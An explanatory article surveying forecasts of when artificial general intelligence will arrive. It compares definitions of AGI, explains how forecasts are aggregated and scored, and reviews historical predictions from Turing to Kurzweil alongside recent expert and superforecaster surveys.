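# Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and whether existing AI could pass human level before anyone announces it

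## What exactly is being forecast when someone forecasts AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build it. Published forecasts of its arrival range from the next few years to the next century. Forecasters disagree partly because they expect the technology to improve at different speeds, and partly because they define AGI differently.

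*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant machines usable in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The name distinguished such machines from "narrow" AI, software that does one kind of thing, such as playing chess.

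### Breadth of ability and level of ability

AGI needs a good deal of both breadth (how many kinds of task a system can handle) and skill (how well it handles each), which are measured separately. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any human but can do almost nothing else. The first large language models (programs that predict the next word of a text) were nearly the reverse, and Musser describes them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* as barely articulate but general.

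*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) classifies AI systems on a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones. The other ranks performance against adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. The "Emerging" level, below these, is roughly that of an unskilled person or slightly better. On this grid AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, is Superhuman but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only Emerging. A general system has to reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some of them. Morris and colleagues think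 Competent AGI comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by "AGI".

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Definitions of it also vary. Morris and colleagues require only that it outperform every individual human across a wide range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. The paper sets AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which leaves an enormous gap between the two milestones. A forecaster with a higher bar for AGI and a lower one for superintelligence could reasonably expect them to arrive almost together.

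### The main definitions side by side

Anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive has to pick a threshold. OpenAI wrote one into its charter in 2018, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), its chief executive's more recent statement of the company's mission, uses the word without defining it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and used two definitions: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and full automation of labour, which concerns occupations.

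Forecasting platforms need criteria that a referee can check. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores public forecasts, therefore sets four concrete tests in its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The prediction market Manifold runs a copy with the same criteria. The newest definition covered here comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments).

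| Definition | What a system must do | What the definition leaves out or open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Be highly autonomous and outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Which humans; how much "most" is; whether physical work counts; abilities with no clear market value |
| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | Reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Physical work; cost; release to the public; the actual list of tasks |
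| HLMI, from Grace and colleagues | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided | Whether anyone adopts it; tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service |
| Full automation of labour, from Grace and colleagues | Make it possible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than people | The same exclusions as HLMI |
| General AI, from Metaculus | As one unified system: pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to unmask it; assemble a complicated model car from instructions; score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a broad exam; solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Cost; long projects; most paid work |
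| AGI, from the Forecasting Research Institute | Be commercially available; outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks; cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour | Physical work; systems that a company keeps to itself |

Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions.

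Whether an AI counts as human-level depends on which humans it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system could know more tax law than 95% of that sample and still be worse at it than nearly every tax lawyer. The LEAP definition would compare the same system with good tax lawyers.

Doing every task is a much higher bar than doing most tasks. HLMI arrives only when there is no task left on which a human worker is better or cheaper, and that includes work outside offices (the same survey included questions about wiring a house and about surgeons). If AI abilities stay uneven, with one system far above humans at some things and below them at others, AI could do most tasks many years before it can do every task.

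Test conditions include tools. Modern models run inside a harness, the software that gives them tools, memory and instructions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the model and harness together. They concede that this awkwardly makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Testing both still seems right for forecasting, since the model and harness would do the work together. But it means an unchanged model could cross a threshold because someone wrote a better harness.

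Wording can also move a date when the substance barely changes. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet in the 2023 survey, the date for an even chance of full automation of labour was about 70 years later than the date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Perhaps people think whole jobs are harder to automate than the tasks within them, or perhaps the preceding questions, about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, made respondents more cautious. The gap is a reason not to treat either date as a precise measure of what the researchers believe.

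### One imagined system, several verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system called Juno. It beats 60% of skilled adults at most mental tasks and 99% of them at mathematics and programming. It learns new tasks quickly from instructions, but it forgets what it has learned within weeks and loses track of projects longer than two weeks. It has no robot body. On difficult jobs it costs eight times as much as a human professional, and the company uses it only in-house.

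Juno is a Competent AGI, though not an Expert AGI, because it clears the 50th percentile on most non-physical tasks and that definition ignores cost and release. Whether it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter is arguable. Juno may outperform the typical person at most desk work, but "highly autonomous" is a stretch for a system that needs rescuing every two weeks, and "most" is also in doubt if physical labour counts. Juno fails HLMI and full automation of labour on cost alone. It could probably pass three of the four Metaculus tests but would fail the model car test. It fails the LEAP definition on skill, price and availability.

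*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, weights ten components of human cognition at 10% each and defines AGI as a score of 100%. If Juno scored zero on long-term memory storage, its total could be at most 90%.

Suppose the company then releases an improved version, Juno 2, which beats the 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation but costs three times as much as a human. Juno 2 meets the LEAP definition, but it fails HLMI because people are still cheaper, and it fails the Metaculus definition because it still can't build the model car. If the company had instead given the original Juno a capable pair of robot arms, Juno might have met the Metaculus definition without getting any better at office work. Several forecasters could therefore agree on every detail of what happened and still give different years for "AGI".

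Some forecasters avoid the word "AGI". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd recommends saying what one means each time, and points to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts dates for a series of narrower milestones. One is the Automated Coder, which could replace all the software engineers at a company building AGI. A later one is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could fully automate AI research and development. These milestones are easier to argue about, though a company's staff could tell much more easily than outsiders when it had reached one.

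### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast gives a probability for every year rather than a single date. F(t) is the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of year t, so it cannot fall as t increases. The median date is the year when F reaches 50%, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the years when it reaches 10% and 90%. Someone with a 10th percentile of 2028, a median of 2035 and a 90th percentile of 2070 thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2028 and 2070, a 10% chance that it comes sooner, and a 10% chance that it comes later or never.

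That lopsided shape is typical because an arrival date can't be earlier than now but can be indefinitely late. The curve usually has a long tail to the right, so the most likely year falls before the median. The combined HLMI forecast from the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives two more points on the same curve, 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. "Researchers expect it in 2047" is a poor summary of a forecast this wide. Adamczewski advises giving two points, such as the 20% and 80% years, instead of the median alone.

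A group's curve also hides how much its members differ. Adamczewski reanalysed the survey by pooling the questions about tasks and occupations and taking the median respondent at each year, which put the 50% point at 2073. The published averages for the separate questions, from the same respondents, gave 2047 and 2116. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave chances from 1% to 60%, so the pooled curve describes a view that few of them held. Answers also varied with the form of the question. Respondents who named a year for each probability reached an even chance of HLMI in 17 years, while those who named a probability for each year reached it in 34.

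It is also worth checking for an "if". In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore passes 50% around 2057, several years after the headline date. (This is rough, because the medians of separate answers needn't combine the way one person's answers would.)

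"AGI by 2030" can't be scored as a forecast unless it comes with a probability and a definition of AGI. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 30% scores 0.09 if 2030 passes without AGI and 0.49 if AGI arrives in time, while someone who gave 90% scores 0.81 or 0.01. Without a stated probability there is no p, and without a definition the two sides will not agree on o. Even when a forecast includes both, a single outcome can't show that 30% was the wrong number, so judging a forecaster takes many resolved questions.

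### Ability, release, economic effect and announcement

Even with a fixed definition and a full probability curve, a forecast could be about when a system exists, when people can use it, when it affects the economy, or when somebody declares that it has arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates the first three. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It later becomes part of widely used products, and later still begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. On this account, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

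The gaps could be long or short. Productivity gains appeared across American manufacturing two to four decades after it first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment, which makes electricity a weak guide. A large economic effect could also come before AGI. Todd notes that an AI that was superb at scientific research but poor at most other jobs might still transform the economy. Some forecasters directly predict the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

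The definitions in the table describe different events. HLMI and full automation of labour depend only on what machines are able to do, and Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Morris and colleagues also define AGI by what a system could do. They object to requiring deployment, since laws or social resistance could hold back a system that was technically ready. The LEAP definition requires a product on the market, and the panel's question adds the condition that experts agree, because they forecast the year by which most of them will agree that AGI exists.

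Unlike the other events, an announcement can come at any point in the sequence. A company might declare AGI on a loose definition years before a strict one is met, or say nothing about a system that would meet the strict one. Metaculus forecasters are predicting when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", in the words of the question's full title. If Juno's makers fitted the robot arms, ran all four tests successfully in private and kept the results secret, the question would stay open even though the ability existed.

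## What did people predict between 1950 and 2015, and what went wrong?

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, made one of the earliest dated forecasts. Turing (1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that a typical interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance" of choosing correctly after five minutes. A machine could meet this forecast by fooling three interrogators in ten, which is far short of AGI.

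Turing supported the date with a rough calculation. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He guessed that thinking used only a small part of this, so 10^9 would be enough for the game. He thought computers were already fast enough, so the remaining problem was programming them. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate about sixty people could write 10^9 digits in fifty years if they threw nothing away. The calculation makes fifty years look feasible, but it gives no reason to choose fifty over thirty or ninety. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments.

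In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said a harder version of the test, with no questions barred, would take "at least 100 years" to pass, according to Diane Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* in IEEE Spectrum. By 2000, no program had done what he forecast in 1950, but large language models did in the 2020s.

### Forecasts and asides from the 1950s and 1960s

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which is now the standard example of early overconfidence. Writers usually date the line to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes it from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage companies. Simon expected people to keep plenty of work because of comparative advantage. Even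 if machines can do every job, more gets done when they take the jobs where their lead is greatest and people do the rest. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks the essay's predictions held up remarkably well.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. That seems right, since HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as able to do the work. But Simon's famous sentence was badly wrong even in context. He firmly claimed that machines would "technologically" be able to do every job, and his point about comparative advantage only affects who would actually do each one.

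Simon had been more specific in a 1957 lecture he wrote with Allen Newell. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs" (quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein). These forecasts failed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The lecture also made a broader claim, that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future", but nobody can score it because it has no date.

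Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime, which is closer to a hope than a forecast. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". His most quoted prediction, which he may never have made, comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article in which the journalist Brad Darrach reported that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, greatly exaggerated what it could do, and called Turing "Ronald".

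The mathematician I. J. Good left the most useful early record, because he gave ranges and revised them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within a century at all. That put it between roughly 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI, would come in 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, before the century ended. By 1970 he expected that machine in 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970 his central date became about fifteen years later, though the targets differ a little.

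Muehlhauser reports that these people were so optimistic because some thought a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and some expected to learn how the mind works within a few years. But Deep Blue played great chess and could do nothing else. During the 1970s, researchers also found that methods which worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger problems.

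Many researchers expected human-level AI to take longer than the famous optimists did. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years, which meant after 2022.

### Waiting for computers to match the brain

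After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Most of the excitement of the early 1980s concerned expert systems, programs that reproduced specialists' decisions in narrow jobs. In the main collection of predictions, Muehlhauser found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three used a newer method of estimating the brain's computing power and extrapolating the growth of computers to find when they would match it.

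In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the processing done in the retina and estimated that the whole brain performs about ten trillion calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010 and personal computers to reach it by 2030. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020, and software of human ability to follow some years later.

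Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029, but he has predicted different things for it. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes him predicting that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a far stronger claim, that an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". He predicts that people will merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a billionfold in 2045. In 2010 Kurzweil scored his own predictions as 86% accurate, but some independent estimates are much lower.

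The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he argued that it is only a small leap from machines as smart as humans to smarter ones. The thirty years ended in 2023, but his wider range runs until 2030.

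Armstrong and Sotala object that hardware arguments treat AI as a matter of "grind", meaning progress that comes fairly predictably with effort and money. People forecast grind, such as the steady growth of computing power, quite well, but they are much worse at forecasting insight. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2012. A hardware forecast therefore needs an argument that no new insight is required, and many forecasters left that out. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure before 2010, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Later forecasters who used computing power focused more on what it takes to train an AI, as well as what it takes to run one.

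### "Never" and "not soon"

Pessimists who said AI would not come soon forecast well. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He also thought first-rate machine translation would need some primitive grasp of meaning and perhaps significant innovation. In 1966 an American advisory committee correctly saw no immediate prospect of machines translating general scientific text.

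Claims that machines would never do something have a much worse record. In 1950 Turing listed things people said machines would never do, including learning from experience, using words properly, having a sense of humour and doing something really new. He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were specialised and had very little memory. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition and that computers cannot have it. Computers now translate routinely, and they learn from experience and use words properly by most ordinary standards. Other items on Turing's list, such as enjoying strawberries and cream, are still unresolved, and it is hard to see what a machine could do to settle them.

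In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people rely on abilities that programmers could not put into explicit steps, such as tolerating ambiguity and telling what is essential from what is incidental. He divided intelligent activity into four types and said that two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only existing model. In a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert dismissed as a muddle Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess.

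Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the original he decided that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. However, AI later succeeded on digital computers, through neural networks that learn from examples. Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of the day, and his claims are less wrong if read that way. He was still too confident, saying in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over", according to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*.

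### The study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to replace anecdotes like these with data. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint. If it gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median member's prediction. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger form of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. The method is crude because "within thirty years" could be a deadline or a range, and he had to judge which from the text.

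The predicted dates ranged widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Still, many of the dates clustered 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, including those in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their distribution looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those that had already failed.

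AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala read one column as showing whether the person making a prediction was an expert, but it almost certainly recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or some other argument. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the analysis by occupation. The last column of the table below comes from AI Impacts' edited version of the data.

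| Predictor's field | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI research | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI research | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurism | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Anything else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

So the groups do differ, although the futurist and "anything else" medians are based on six predictions each. The differences may not reflect expertise, because people who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it.

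AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group edited the data. It removed duplicates, survey summaries, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years and some entries that weren't about general AI, then added a few missing predictions, which left 65. All six predictions from before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead, the overall median, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Surveys gave dates very roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting views are keener to publish them. The sample is also narrow. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of the 65 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews.

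AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also finds a flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in both 1980 and 2000, half of forecasters said "ten years" and half said "forty years". By 2012 only the ten-year forecasts would have failed, so the failed forecasts should have much shorter timelines than the full set. If the timelines are instead similar, recent forecasters must have given different answers from earlier ones, which undercuts the inference that they were making the same mistakes. A direct comparison is better evidence for Armstrong and Sotala's worry, because very similar proportions of predictions from before and after 2000 placed AI a given number of years away.

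### Do people predict AGI just before they die?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, proposed the Maes–Garreau law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium. In 1993, the computer scientist Pattie Maes had plotted the dates by which people expected to upload their minds into computers against the years they would turn seventy. According to a colleague, the dates matched for each person, but Maes did not keep the data. Kelly then charted predictions of the Singularity and found that about half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100.

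People don't seem to have generally predicted that human-level AI would arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts checked whether older people predicted shorter waits, as they would if everyone expected AI at the end of their own life. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

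That is strong evidence against the claim that people predict human-level AI will arrive in the last few years of their lives. They could still favor dates within their lifetimes, since almost anyone can expect to live another twenty years, and a guess of twenty years would fit that preference. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the stronger claim might still hold for mind uploading, which would save the predictor from death more directly than human-level AI would.

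### What the failures are worth as evidence

The failure of past forecasts doesn't show how far away AGI is, though sceptics often cite it against new ones. As long as AGI has not arrived, every forecast that named a year now past must be wrong, however good the forecaster's judgement was. In 2026 we would see the same unbroken record of failure whether AGI was one year away or a hundred. Most of the 95 predictions had not come due when Armstrong and Sotala counted them, and since the median date was 2030, about half still haven't.

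Old failures count against a new forecast to the extent that it repeats the mistakes behind them. Simon's wrong guess in 1960 should barely lower anyone's confidence in a new forecasting method unless that method relies on something Simon relied on, such as the assumption that success on tidy problems will carry over to messy ones. Some modern forecasts do rely on that assumption, and the history is a fair objection to them. A forecaster who extrapolates a measured trend can at least check it every few months, which Simon and Minsky could not do.

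The record gives reason to doubt unaided expert judgement. Armstrong and Sotala compared AGI forecasting with what psychologists know about expertise. Experts do well on repeated problems with quick feedback, but the arrival of AGI is a single event with no feedback until it happens. Even thirty years of building AI gives a researcher almost no practice at predicting when AGI will arrive. Experts also disagree so widely that most of them must be far off, whatever the true date is. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous artificial intelligence predictions*, a follow-up on five famous predictions, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh found that experts were generally overconfident and that models were better than expert judgement.

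Predicting AGI in "about twenty years" in every decade can be rational. If AGI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, given that it had not arrived already, the median wait would be twenty years, and it would still be twenty years after a decade of waiting. But someone with this view should also give about a 30% chance to AGI arriving within ten years and a 25% chance to it taking more than forty. Few of the early forecasters gave any such spread. John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, did so in 1977, when he said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". That range is too wide to help anyone make plans, but it was probably a fair statement of what he could judge by intuition.

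## What do researchers, forecasters and company leaders now predict?

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a small research group, has asked AI researchers for probabilities as well as dates. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI goes to people who have recently published at top AI venues. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when AI Impacts began inviting authors from six venues instead of two. About 15% of those invited in 2023 took part.

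A low response rate matters if the people who answer hold different views from the people who don't. For this reason, one reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum summary of the 2023 results, declined to conclude much about what AI researchers in general think of AI risk. The same concern applies to their AGI dates. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring. But they could only compare groups using information they had about everyone invited, and that did not include when non-respondents expected AGI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, attributes some of the doubts about the survey's credibility to a terse write-up of the 2022 results.

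For each question, half of the respondents get a fixed-probability version and estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half get a fixed-year version and estimate how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 50 years, for full automation of labour). Everyone answering about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) assumes that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the forecasts leave out events such as a world war.

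The questions have hardly changed since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so it is reasonable to compare the results over time. The combined forecast, as quoted in Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for full automation of labour fell from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, takes the drop as a sign that ChatGPT surprised researchers as much as everyone else.

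AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The answers were 21 months old by then, and some were already outdated. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) notes that the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, the month the survey results came out.

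### From one researcher's answers to a headline date

Suppose a respondent to the 2023 survey gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. These were the median answers in the fixed-probability half. The survey team fits a gamma distribution, a lopsided hump with a long tail to the right, to these three points. Its height at t years from the survey is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), where k sets the shape and θ stretches it in time. The team chooses the k and θ that minimise the sum of (p − q)² over the three points, where p is the probability the respondent stated and q is the fitted probability of HLMI within the same number of years.

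For this respondent, the best fit is roughly k = 1.6 and θ = 15.5 years. The curve gives 9% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50, very close to the original answers. It also gives probabilities that the respondent did not, such as 24% within 10 years and 82% within 40.

A second, hypothetical respondent saw the fixed-year version and gave its median answers of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The survey team combines answers by averaging respondents' probabilities at each year. At 20 years the average is (50 + 30)/2 = 40%, and at 40 years it is (82 + 50)/2 = 66%. If the second respondent's probability rises in a straight line between 20 and 40 years, the average passes 50% after about 26 or 27 years, or around 2050. The team got the published date of 2047 by doing this with 1,714 people.

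The two imaginary respondents differ only because of how the question was asked. Adamczewski found the same pattern for a much easier milestone, automating a shop assistant's work. Among respondents asked how likely this was by given years, the median answer was a 90% chance by 2073. At least 85% of the other half, who were asked to name the year when the chance would reach 90%, chose an earlier one. Offering 40 or 50 years as an option may make such waits seem reasonable, though the survey can't show whether that causes the difference.

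Curve-fitting also introduces errors. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed.

The method of combining people's answers matters much more. Averaging the years people name would give a useless result. For full automation of labour, the median researcher gave a 50% chance within 70 years, but the mean answer was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers. Averaging probabilities avoids that problem, but the average barely reflects how sure the doubters are. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the average is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average only falls to 5.05%.

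Averaging also gives strange results when opinion splits into camps. Asked about full automation by 2100, one large cluster of researchers gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The doubters hold the average down for centuries, so the published curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski's median curve, which pools tasks and occupations, is steeper, rising from 20% in 2048 to 80% in 2103. But he has very low confidence that the median improves on the mean, and there doesn't seem to be a correct choice. Either curve hides wide disagreement, since the middle half of individual forecasts for 2103 ran from 25% to 100%.

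### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour appears in the raw answers, so it does not come from curve-fitting or averaging. Half the researchers were asked when a given probability would be reached, and their median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away for tasks and 70 years away for occupations. The other half were asked for the probability by a given year, and their median for 20 years ahead was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

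One explanation is that the second question asks for more. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would certainly take longer, but the survey asks only about feasibility. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured a few jobs, like the priesthood, that would stay with humans even if machines were better at every task. The survey tells respondents to exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, so this explains the gap only if many of them forgot the instruction. Some probably did, but that seems unlikely to account for a difference of seventy years.

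Another pair of answers makes explanations of this kind look less promising. Researchers also estimated the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job, and the median was 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043. A machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so these probabilities should be at least as high as those for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But the median for HLMI, among the half of respondents asked about fixed years, was higher, at 10% by 2033 and 30% by 2043. When researchers read "every task", they don't seem to imagine a machine that can do their own job.

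Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out on the spot, guided by whatever the question made them think of. A question about an occupation makes people picture a whole person with colleagues and responsibilities, while one about "tasks" may remind them of things AI already does well. If so, neither 2047 nor 2116 should be treated as the main result. Adamczewski found that writers have reported 2047 far more often, so the public impression of what researchers believe leans towards shorter timelines.

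### The panel that forecasts its own agreement

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys meant to record what experts and the public believe about AI and why. In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

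The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, because agreement can be counted. Its definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and no referee could test a system in all of them. The forecast is therefore about what panellists will believe, and that date may differ from when AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, and expects the panel to take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. Someone who thinks an impressive product will convince the panel too early should give a date before they expect AGI to exist. The 20% chance that most panellists won't agree before 2100 includes the possibility that AGI exists by then but they still disagree about whether it does.

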